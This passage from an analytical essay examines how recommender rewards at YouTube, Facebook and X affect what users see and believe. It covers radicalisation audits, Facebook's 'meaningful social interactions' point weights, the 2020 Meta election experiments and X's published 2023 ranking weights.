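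The speed of the search makes the choice of M more important. The engineers estimate that they ran between one and ten experiments a week with their earlier workflow and that the agents run about a hundred. If M has a flaw that a reward can exploit, a search ten or more times as fast will probably find it sooner, even if nobody intends it to. Testing many candidates also makes it more likely that a winner won partly by luck. The new reward's gain on its own surface is far too clear to be luck, but the YouTube-level gains are closer to the margin of error, and a repeat test could well find them smaller.

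Business metrics from A/B tests also don't resolve outside complaints about YouTube, whether about recommendations of extreme videos, which auditors have studied with automated accounts, or about compulsive use, the subject of a jury verdict in 2026. YouTube already has the means to answer the narrower question of whether viewers were more satisfied. It could survey random samples of people with the old and new rewards, keep some users on the old one for a year, and publish both groups' ratings. Christakopoulou and colleagues reported how actual star ratings moved when they changed the reward, but the results for the agents' reward include no such figure.

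## YouTube: did the recommender lead viewers to extreme videos?

The best-known complaint about YouTube's reward is that it radicalised people. In the strongest version, a recommender rewarded for watch time learned that extreme videos keep people watching, and so led viewers who had not gone looking for such videos towards them in small steps. If true, this would be preference shift on a huge scale.

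The full allegation is true only if YouTube recommended extreme videos to people who did not already watch them, the recommendations became more extreme as people followed them, people clicked on them, their opinions changed, and the reward was the cause. A study can support one of these claims without bearing on the others. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates two ideas that critics often confuse. In a filter bubble, a recommender offers more of what someone already watches, and in a rabbit hole, its recommendations also become more extreme. The allegation depends on rabbit holes, which are much harder to find than filter bubbles.

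### Where the allegation came from

Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer, spent several months with the team working on YouTube's recommendations. In The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018), he said that "watch time was the priority" and everything else was a distraction. He had also written a program that searched for a word, opened one of the results and followed the "up next" suggestions through several layers. In VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories*, he blamed the focus on watch time for recommendations of videos about a flat earth or autism and vaccines.

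Chaslot is a good source on what the company wanted to increase while he worked there. But he left in 2013, according to Using Data's *But there are so many of them*, two years before YouTube began to rebuild the recommender around neural networks, so he had no inside knowledge of what the later systems learned. His program had no viewing history, so it recorded what YouTube offered to new viewers.

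The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci popularized the allegation in her March 2018 New York Times column, "YouTube, the Great Radicalizer". *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation* recounts her examples, in which videos of Donald Trump led to white supremacists and Holocaust deniers, and videos of Bernie Sanders led to left-wing conspiracy theories.

A Bloomberg investigation from April 2019, republished in the Daily Herald as *YouTube executives ignored warnings, letting toxic videos run rampant*, drew on interviews with more than twenty current and former employees. Yonatan Zunger, a privacy engineer who left Google in 2016, had proposed keeping videos that came close to breaking the rules on the site but removing them from recommendations. YouTube rejected the proposal, then adopted much the same policy in January 2019. Another employee grouped "alt-right"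 videos as a category and found that its engagement was comparable to that of music, sports and gaming. These accounts are fairly strong evidence that people at YouTube knew borderline videos were popular and that managers were slow to act, but they provide little evidence about how the recommendations affected viewers.

The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019) followed one viewer, Caleb Cain, a college dropout from West Virginia who gave the reporter a log of more than 12,000 videos. In late 2014, YouTube recommended him a self-help video by Stefan Molyneux, a talk show host who also attacked feminism. In 2016, Cain watched nearly 4,000 videos, more than double the previous year's number, and most came from far-right channels. In 2018, his recommendations began to include left-wing creators who imitated the style of the right, and he started to change his mind again.

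The article connects such stories to reinforcement learning and calls the REINFORCE recommender a "long-term addiction machine". It quotes Minmin Chen, lead author of the paper on that system, as saying that it could "lead the users toward a different state". But Cain's move to the right was complete by election night in 2016, and YouTube probably introduced the system later, since Chen described it in February 2019 as YouTube's most successful launch in two years. If a recommender's reward influenced him, it did so through an earlier system that learned from watch time without planning over a sequence of recommendations.

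YouTube denied the allegation. Officials told The New York Times that in internal tests, people who watched an extreme video then received more moderate suggestions on average. The officials declined to share the data. A spokeswoman told Bloomberg that extreme content generally performs badly on the site, and that since 2017 the recommender had used a "responsibility" measure that included satisfaction surveys.

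### Comment trails and browsing records

*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) looked for people who had moved from milder channels to extreme ones. The researchers collected 72 million comments on 330,925 videos and sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertained white nationalist ideas but disavowed white supremacy. The "Alt-right" supported ideas such as a white ethnostate. The researchers used popular media channels for comparison.

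The team then followed commenters from year to year. Of those who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017, and whom the team could still trace in 2018, about 12% had by then commented on at least one Alt-right video, compared with at most about 5% of those who had commented only on media channels. The team also traced roughly 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 back to an earlier year in which they had commented only on the milder groups.

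Comments are an imperfect record of viewing, but the team found that only five of 900 sampled comments criticised the video, so most commenters were probably sympathetic. The audience did move towards more extreme videos, but the recommender may not have been the cause. Someone who enjoys one kind of contrarian politics is more likely than average to take up another, whatever YouTube suggests, and a bitter American election in these years may also have contributed.

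The same paper contains a direct test of the recommender, with much weaker results. Between May and July 2019, the team collected more than two million video recommendations without logging in. Only about 0.1% of the recommendations on Alt-lite videos led to Alt-right channels, and none on media videos did. The lists of related channels on YouTube's channel pages led to Alt-right channels more often. Someone who started at an Alt-lite channel and followed five of these links at random had about a 1 in 25 chance of reaching one. Ribeiro and colleagues avoid bold claims about the recommender, partly because they had no personalised recommendations and partly because it might have promoted such content more widely in the past.

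Browsing panels record what people watch, including the great majority who never comment. Homa Hosseinmardi's team used one in *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2021), with records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues summarise the findings from such panels in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023): on average, people did not watch more radical content as the months passed or as a session went on, and those who watched it also tended to seek out similar material elsewhere on the web. Many views of radical videos also began with a link on another site.

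Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) combined survey answers with browser plug-in data from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Extreme channels made up little of what participants watched. The people who watched these channels were often already subscribers and tended to hold hostile attitudes towards women before YouTube suggested the next video. This makes it less likely that the recommender was introducing these channels to unsuspecting people in 2020. But as Liu and colleagues point out, the recommender could have introduced the subscribers to these channels earlier.

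A small share of viewing can also involve many people. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube and problematic content, cites a plug-in study in which 9.2% of participants had watched a video from an extremist channel, and 22.1% had watched one from a looser network that ranged from white nationalists to conservative and libertarian commentators. The review also reports that six of seven studies implicate the recommender in pathways to extremist content, though several of the six show only that such content was a few clicks away.

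### Accounts that follow the recommender

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, ran the largest sock-puppet audit. They trained 100,000 automated accounts, each of which watched 100 videos from one of five political categories, for 30 seconds a video. Then they recorded each account's homepage and followed the "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. To place a video politically, they looked at the Twitter users who had shared it and counted how many prominent figures on the left (L) and right (R) those users followed:

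slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

The slant scale runs from −1 to +1, and "very right" starts at +0.6. The homepage showed a clear filter bubble. For accounts trained on very-right videos, the first video was also very right 65.5% of the time, and the matching figure on the left was 58%. Along the "up next" trail, very-right accounts received about 37% more very-right suggestions by the end than at the start. The average slant of those very-right videos barely rose, from 0.77 to 0.79, although it could only have moved between 0.6 and 1. The team found no such drift for accounts with moderate histories, which matter most for a claim about ordinary viewers.

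Haroon and colleagues also checked the recommendations against lists of 4,150 problematic channels. At most 2.5% of recommendations came from these channels, but over 32% of all accounts, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, encountered at least one. These figures are consistent because if each step has an independent 2.5% chance of producing such a video, about 40% of accounts would encounter at least one within 20 steps. Both figures depend on a broad definition of "problematic", since the lists include socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web as well as QAnon and white identitarian channels.

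A person with the same history might have ignored every one of these suggestions, or searched for something worse. The 2023 paper by Hosseinmardi and colleagues tries to separate the user's choices from the recommender's. The team began with the browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and picked 125 viewing histories, 93 of them with heavy far-right viewing. For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos in the same order, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed simple rules: take the top video in the sidebar, take a random one from the sidebar, or take a random one from the homepage. The team defined the user's preference as a difference:

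preference = partisanship of what the user watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

Under all three rules, the real users ended up with more partisan videos than the rule-following bots. The opposite would be expected if the recommender were pulling people towards extremes. The baseline gap was 0.047 for the homepage, 0.029 for the top sidebar video and 0.016 for a random sidebar video, on a scale where the standard deviation across videos was 0.08. The gap was small for centrist users and largest for those who had watched the most far-right material.

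In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to watching the videos a centrist user had watched. Far-right suggestions disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos. A few were still on the homepage after 90, and a longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adjust. So someone who has lost interest in far-right videos may still see them on the homepage.

Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, presented the results as more evidence against the idea that algorithms cause political dysfunction, and quoted Manoel Ribeiro, the lead author of the comment study and a co-author of this one. The results are the best evidence available on the average recommendation after 2019. But the team treats what real users did as their preference, and those users had been choosing from YouTube's suggestions for years. If recommendations helped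 to form their tastes in 2016, the method counts those tastes as the users' own.

The comparison also lacks a baseline in which YouTube makes no recommendations. If two of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot that picks at random will choose a far-right video about 7% of the time. The recommender will look moderate next to a person who always picks one, even though it may be what keeps supplying that person with far-right videos.

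### Experiments with altered recommendations

Liu and colleagues measured opinions directly. They built a website that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage with 8,883 people. In the first three, participants answered a survey and, a week later, watched an opening video. They then chose up to four more, each from a set of four suggestions taken from YouTube's own recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a balanced system, which suggested two videos from each side, or a slanted one, which suggested three out of four from the side of the video just watched. The fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole hypothesis by showing people a fixed sequence of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more so.

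The slanted system changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed. It had no substantial detectable effect on their policy views, hostility towards the other party or trust in the media. The opening video did shift moderates' views, so the surveys could detect at least some changes in opinion.

This is the only design here that randomises recommendations and then measures what people believe. The slanted system was more one-sided than YouTube's real one, so the results also give some evidence of what a worse recommender would do. But participants watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, while Cain watched for years. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long exposure or on small groups of vulnerable people. Their results are evidence against mass persuasion in a single sitting, but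 few critics had claimed that this was happening.

### Shorts and the newer audits

Nearly all of this research concerns ordinary videos on desktop computers. In April 2025, *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reported that nobody had audited YouTube Shorts. An audit appeared that July. According to Tubefilter's *Research shows that YouTube Shorts steers from viewers away from political content* (2025), a team led by Mert Can Cakmak classified 685,842 videos and found that recommendations tended to move from political subjects towards ordinary entertainment.

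That result conflicts with a premise of the original allegation, that political and extreme videos hold attention best. For most people, comedy or sport may well hold it better. A recommender rewarded for engagement would then move most viewers away from politics while still showing a minority as much political outrage as they will watch.

Audits in 2026 have addressed narrower questions. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines news recommendations during the French presidential campaign of 2022, and *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking* (2026) examines the role of data from other websites. Audits have also become harder because YouTube has withdrawn the features of its data service that made many earlier ones possible, as *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) notes. The strong claim still appears in teaching material such as *A Primer on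 Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), which presents the rabbit hole as an established fact.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because audits measure what YouTube recommends, while panels measure what people click. A recommender can offer videos that match viewers' existing views and are occasionally extreme, as Haroon and colleagues found, even if most people don't click the extreme ones, as the panels suggest.

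In 2019 YouTube made changes that stopped it recommending many borderline videos, and it later claimed that this cut the time people spent watching them by 50–70%. Ribeiro's recommendation data, the 2020 plug-in study, the counterfactual bots and the experiments all came after the first of these changes. Only the comment trails and the 2021 panel go back further, and neither recorded what YouTube had recommended. If YouTube's figure is accurate, it weakens the company's defence, because recommendations had then been responsible for much of the time people spent on borderline videos before 2019. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that outsiders can't test this, since they would have to recreate YouTube as it was before the changes.

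Averages can also hide a large effect on a small minority of users. Suppose a recommender doubled the extreme viewing of 1% of users, from 10 hours a month to 20, and had no effect on anyone else. The average would rise by six minutes a month per person, which a panel study could easily miss. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite 250 million American users, 1% of whom would be 2.5 million people. Their bot experiments covered heavy far-right viewers and found no push towards extremes, but can't show how those people became heavy viewers.

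There is little evidence that YouTube has moved large numbers of ordinary viewers towards extremism since 2019. The same claim about earlier years is unproven, and the 2021 panel is evidence against it. There is better evidence that the recommender gives partisans more of what they already watch, that some of its suggestions come from extremist or conspiracist channels, and that before 2019 it probably gave borderline videos a much larger audience than they would otherwise have had. It may also have changed the views of some people like Cain, but nobody has measured how many.

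### Whether the reward was to blame

None of the studies compared one reward with another. A sock-puppet audit records the output of the whole system, which also depends on the available videos and the moderation rules. Liu and colleagues changed the slant of the suggestions by hand, not by changing the reward. To isolate the effect of the reward, YouTube would have to run an A/B test of two rewards with the same videos and moderation rules.

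Comparing viewing before and after YouTube changed its recommender doesn't isolate the effect of the reward either. YouTube switched the reward to watch time in March 2012, and a month later it let all creators earn money from advertisements. Many right-wing creators already made long video essays and podcasts, as The New York Times observed, so their videos became more profitable at almost the same time as the recommender began to favour them. An increase in viewing could have come from the new reward, a larger supply of these videos or the politics of the time. A decrease after the 2019 changes would also be hard to attribute to the reward, because YouTube kept certain videos out of recommendations whatever their predicted reward.

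Some argue that the audience would have found this material anyway. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) describes a supply-and-demand view of online extremism, in which viewers' own wishes are the main cause. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite a study which found that when Parler, a right-wing social network, shut down, its users got their conspiracy theories from other sites. This is a reasonable objection to blaming the recommender alone. But what Cain wanted to watch was not fixed, since he went to YouTube for self-help.

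Cain's case also raises a doubt about survey-based rewards, which help when people regret what they have watched. He did not regret the videos at the time. He said they gave him a sense of belonging, and if YouTube had surveyed him in 2016, he would probably have given many of them five stars.

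## Facebook: the 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook employees changed the reward repeatedly and recorded what happened, and journalists have published some of their findings. Nobody outside YouTube has been able to compare its rewards in this way. The largest change at Facebook came in January 2018, when the company began to rank its News Feed, the main scroll of posts, by a score for interactions between people. It called these "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and accepted that people would spend less time on the site. Critics later blamed the score for making posts in the feed angrier.

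### Why Facebook changed the goal

Facebook's feed already took account of how many people reacted to, commented on or shared a post. Mosseri, the head of News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018) that Facebook would also predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends, and rank those higher. Posts from publishers and businesses would get less space. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said research had found that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. By its public account, Facebook was correcting a misspecified reward, as YouTube had done when it stopped optimising for views.

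Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article that drew on leaked internal documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares declined through 2017. Personal posts had been declining for years, and employees feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. A data scientist said in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined", though they suspected that professional video was part of the problem.

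The two reasons are compatible. An employee gave both in a training video and added that people will probably leave an app that is bad for them. But Facebook chose a count of interactions as its proxy for well-being.

### What each interaction was worth

Facebook's internal point system gave a like one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five points, and a "significant" comment, message, reshare or RSVP earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the two people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

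Merrill and Oremus (2021) used the same leak to trace the longer history of the reaction weights for The Washington Post, in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. The table combines the two accounts.

| Date | Value compared with a like |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Each emoji reaction (love, haha, wow, sad, angry): 5 |
| 2018 | MSI points: reaction 5, reshare without text 5, significant comment or reshare 30 |
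| Later cut, also dated 2018 | Each emoji reaction: 4 |
| 2020 | Each emoji reaction: 1.5 |
| September 2020 | Angry: 0. Love and sad: 2 |

Around the time of the last change, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments. Until then, a comment containing only a full stop had counted as much as 15 likes, and people seeking a wider audience had exploited this. It was a simple case of reward hacking, in which the number of comments rose without any conversation.

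Facebook based the weights partly on a survey of more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive, according to a CNN report carried by KVIA. Respondents cared more about whom they interacted with than about the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers better than it supports a 30-to-1 ratio between comments and likes. Facebook also often set very high weights for features it wanted people to adopt, and live video could count up to 600 times. According to one internal document, this caused the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos.

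In an invented example of how the 2018 points could work, Facebook predicts how 1,000 people would respond to each of two posts, a neighbour's photo of a restored garden and an attack on a politician.

| Predicted responses | Points each | Garden photo | Political attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 100 | 20 |
| Emoji reactions | 5 | 10 (love) | 15 (angry) |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 0 | 3 |
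| Significant comments | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| **Total points** | | **210** | **470** |

The garden photo gets five times as many likes as the attack but scores much lower. Comments account for 360 of the attack's 470 points, and the score does not distinguish a quarrel from a friendly exchange. If all interactions with the photo were between friends and all those with the attack were between strangers, the multiplier for friends would have to be at least 2.24 times the multiplier for strangers for the photo to match or exceed the attack's score.

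Cutting the weight of the angry reaction to zero doesn't reverse the order either. With the reaction weights of September 2020 and everything else unchanged, the attack still ranks first, by 395 points to 180. The weight on comments matters much more in this example. If all the other weights keep their original values, the attack ranks first whenever a comment is worth more than four likes.

### Tuning by hand

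Facebook ranked posts with a value model whose weights people chose and then adjusted through A/B tests. It did not use reinforcement learning to find the sequence of posts that would produce the most interaction, although it did use reinforcement learning for notifications. Examples of the work on these weights in Gizmodo's directory of the leaked documents include "Planned MSI Metric Changes in 2020" and "Should We Reduce the MSI Weight of Sticker Comments?"

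The case still belongs with the others because the outer cycle of proposing and testing changes selected for whatever raised the chosen numbers. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell, as Facebook had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. By the company's measures, the change had worked. Facebook also used MSI both in ranking posts and in judging changes to the ranking. If MSI gave too much weight to quarrels, an A/B test that used it as its measure would count more quarrelling as an improvement.

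Facebook tried to limit the damage with demotions, which lowered the scores of posts that its systems suspected of being harmful. In 2019 a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but some rare posts reached a billion, and a demotion that halved such a score would still leave the post at the top of the feed. An employee wrote of the "scary thought" that civic demotions were not working.

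### Publishers and parties adapt

People who need an audience study what a recommender rewards and produce more of it. In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to a Facebook official about the success of one of his company's posts, a list of things that white people are guilty of saying. It had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment counted as significant, the comments alone were worth 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about self-care and animals struggled to find an audience. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

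BuzzFeed had reason to resent the change, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. The change also didn't help every divisive publisher. Breitbart, a hyperpartisan right-wing site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same period, while ABC News lost 12%. Facebook had cut the space for publishers in general, so a publisher could lose readers overall even if its angriest posts did better than its others.

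Political parties gave similar accounts. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated the party's posts had shifted from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the change to the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard comparable complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

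These are self-reports, and a party that has decided to attack its rivals may want to blame an algorithm. But the admissions are unflattering, and they fit what the points rewarded. Statistics on the tone of debate are harder to interpret. Constella Intelligence, a risk-protection firm, found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% in 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could also explain the rise.

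Adaptation of this kind also takes time. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) argues for studying long periods, partly because news organisations adapt to ranking changes and users' altered behaviour then influences the algorithm. A test lasting a few weeks would miss most of this.

### What employees measured

The best-known claim from the leak concerns the angry reaction. In 2019, Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content. This correlation doesn't show how much further such posts spread because angry reactions were worth five points.

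Angry reactions were also rare. An internal document from 2020 put them at 429 million a week, against 63 billion likes and 11 billion "love" reactions. Even at five points each, they would have earned only about 3% as many points as likes. They could have mattered a great deal for the few posts that attracted them, but not for the average post. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the Post's headline singled out anger when Facebook had given all five reactions the same weight. The objection is fair, but the uniform weight was part of the problem. Zuckerberg had publicly encouraged a user to express dislike with the angry reaction, and the formula counted those reactions in favour of showing more posts of the same kind.

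The better evidence comes from measurements made after Facebook changed the reward. When it set the weight to zero in September 2020, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Facebook changed other weights at about the same time, though, and Merrill and Oremus do not explain how the data scientists separated the effects.

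Facebook also took a long time to lower the weight it gave reactions. Before it gave them five points, an employee had warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam and abuse. Employees proposed lower weights in 2019, but Facebook dropped the plan for a worldwide change at the last minute. Some employees resisted for non-commercial reasons, arguing that anger is a basic human emotion and that posts which provoke it may be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Scoring emotions differently would have required Facebook to say which ones it preferred.

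Reshares may have mattered more. When Facebook decided whether to show Ana a post, it estimated whether she would interact with it. It also made a prediction, called downstream MSI, of whether other people would comment on the post or share it if Ana passed it to her friends and they passed it on. A post could therefore rank high in Ana's feed because of arguments it might start among people she had never met. Internal researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares".

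In early tests, reducing the weight of downstream MSI for posts on civic and health topics lowered the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Hagey and Horwitz give no figure for the effect. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other topics. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". An undated internal Facebook document gives a practical reason for the extension. The software that identified civic posts missed many of them in high-risk countries, so a rule limited to civic posts would have protected people least there.

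The internal evidence is strong that particular weights spread particular kinds of bad content, but only suggestive that the 2018 change made Facebook as a whole angrier. In repeated surveys that summer, many users felt that their feeds had become worse, but according to another memo, they found posts from close connections more meaningful, and these posts were more trustworthy. Data scientists concluded that the heavy weight on reshares had amplified angry voices. Neither newspaper reports a measurement of anger across the feed that compares people on the new ranking with people still on the old one.

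### The "bad for the world" test

The New York Times reported one experiment before the leak, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020). Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", and posts with a large audience were more likely to be rated bad. Facebook then trained a model to predict these answers and demoted the posts that the model predicted users would call bad.

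"The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," the team wrote in its summary of the first version. Sessions are the number of times people opened Facebook, a measure that executives watched closely. The second version demoted more posts, but less strongly. It left more objectionable posts in the feed, had no effect on sessions or time spent, and won approval.

This is the clearest published case of Facebook weighing stated preferences against its business measures. Users had said what they thought was bad for the world, and Facebook could predict it, but the company decided how far to act on it based on the number of visits. Roose and colleagues do not give the length of the test, so it is unclear whether the stronger version would have reduced visits in the long run. The early loss could have reversed, as the early gain did in the two-year Facebook experiment described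 earlier.

Facebook disputed the motives that reporters attributed to it. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. Another, Andy Stone, told the Journal that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find some way to exploit any optimisation and that Facebook had a team to find and limit such problems. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021) denied that Facebook systematically ignored inconvenient research. He argued that the Journal had quoted selectively and that the drawbacks of some proposed fixes outweighed their benefits.

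Clegg's point about selection is fair, since many of the quoted employees were assigned to look for harm. Facebook also adopted several of their proposals. But Clegg did not discuss the weights, and in August 2021 Facebook announced that it would expand tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said the disadvantages of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for such sensitive topics.

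### The 2020 election experiments

If Facebook's ranking was making people more hostile to their political opponents, people moved off it might become less hostile. Guess and colleagues, a team of outside academics and researchers at Facebook's parent company, Meta, tested this in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023). The study included about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, all of whom had consented (Princeton SPIA, 2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group saw the newest posts first, and a control group kept the ordinary ranking.

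The new order increased the share of Facebook content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Yet the researchers found no significant difference in hostility towards the other party, views on issues, knowledge of the news or turnout.

Other experiments in the same project gave similar results. When researchers removed all reshares from some people's feeds, the proportion of content from untrustworthy news sources fell from 6.2% to 2.5%, but polarisation did not measurably change. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023) reports an experiment with 23,377 users in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in eight measures of attitudes. An experiment on X had a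 contrasting result.

The three Facebook experiments that found no detectable change in hostility could still have missed a small one. The economist Tom Cunningham (2023), who also led the study of non-engagement signals discussed earlier, calculates that they could rule out only effects larger than about 0.03 standard deviations, after an average of a month and a half. In the United States, such hostility grew by about 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years, or roughly 0.003 every month and a half if the growth was even. So even if Facebook had caused all of that growth and the new feed had stopped it, the experiments would probably have missed the effect.

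Cunningham thinks that social media, including Facebook, probably does not account for most of the growth in American polarisation. Polarisation was rising for 20 years before social media existed, it grew fastest among the people least likely to be online, and many other countries show no similar trend. He relies on this evidence more than on the experiments.

A separate criticism is that the control group's feed changed during the experiment. Several days after the 3 November election, as false claims of fraud spread, Zuckerberg agreed to give more weight to a secret score for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and hyperpartisan pages less so. This was one of 63 emergency measures that Facebook introduced during the experiment, and Guess and colleagues did not report them in their study. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*,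 Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate Meta dataset to estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until March 2021. They argue that Guess and colleagues had partly measured a temporary feed, so readers may wrongly conclude that Facebook's normal ranking limits misinformation.

The correction can be roughly estimated. Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency measures had cut such content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment, the difference without them would have been about 22%. The measures were active for just over half of the period, so the true correction should be smaller. On these figures, the ranked feed still contained less untrustworthy content, though the difference was smaller than the published result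 suggests. But the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues compared one period with another, so a surge of election rumours could have hidden part of the drop. Bagchi and colleagues' criticism also applies more directly to the finding about what people saw than to the one about their attitudes.

Guess and colleagues replied that their conclusions stood and that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook was using at the time. They had warned in their original paper that a different ranking could have produced different results. According to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, Meta said it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, but Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not discussed them widely.

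In the project's newest experiment, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues made a larger cut, showing people about 70% less content from sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. They again found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of that content. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies misinformation at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), points out in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) that for the average Facebook user this meant removing about three posts out of 250 a day, from a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned up.

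None of these experiments tested the reward that Facebook introduced in 2018, because by the time they began, Facebook had lowered the weights on reactions and removed downstream MSI for civic and health posts. The chronological feed was also an odd alternative to test, because Facebook's employees had proposed better weights in the leaked documents and, as Tech Policy Press notes, had never treated a chronological feed as a reasonable option.

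More seriously, the experiments could not measure the effect that the Polish party described. As *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* points out, ranking can influence attitudes indirectly by changing what people choose to post. A party that writes harsher posts to rank higher sends them to followers in both the treatment and control groups, so this is one of the shared harms that A/B tests miss. To measure it, Facebook would have to assign different ranking weights to whole countries or language communities and see whether the parties in each began to write differently.

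## X: what the feed rewards and what users say they want

X, called Twitter until July 2023, is the only major social network to publish parts of its recommendation code, as Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes. It first did so in spring 2023. Users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". This let researchers compare the two without the company's help and ask users whether they wanted the posts that the ranking picked.

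### The weights of 2023

Twitter's ranker was a value model, like Facebook's, with fixed weights on the predicted probabilities of ten actions. PostEverywhere, a social media software company, lists the weights from the code.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | +75 |
| Reply | +13.5 |
| Opening the author's profile and liking or replying to a post | +12 |
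| Opening the conversation and liking or replying | +11 |
| Opening the conversation and staying two minutes | +10 |
| Repost | +1 |
| Like | +0.5 |
| Watching at least half of a video | +0.005 |
| Negative feedback | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

A reply therefore counted as much as 27 likes. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* quotes an early reading of the code in which a reply was worth 27 reposts, twice the weight in the table. Either Twitter changed the number or somebody misread it.

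In an invented example, Twitter has to order two posts for one user. A friend has posted a photo, and the user has a 20% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying, and a 0.2% chance of writing a reply that the friend answers. A politician the user dislikes has posted a boast. The user has a 4% chance of liking it, a 6% chance of replying, a 0.4% chance of giving negative feedback and a 0.02% chance of reporting it. Their scores are

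friend: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 + 0.002 × 75 = 0.385

politician: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 13.5 − 0.004 × 74 − 0.0002 × 369 ≈ 0.460

The politician's post ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like the friend's photo. Almost all of the post's score comes from the expected reply, and the formula scores an insulting reply the same as a complimentary one. The negative weights do lower the post's score, and if the chance of negative feedback were just over 0.5% instead of 0.4%, the friend's photo would rank first. So the reward did include a kind of stated preference, but one that depends on controls most users rarely touch.

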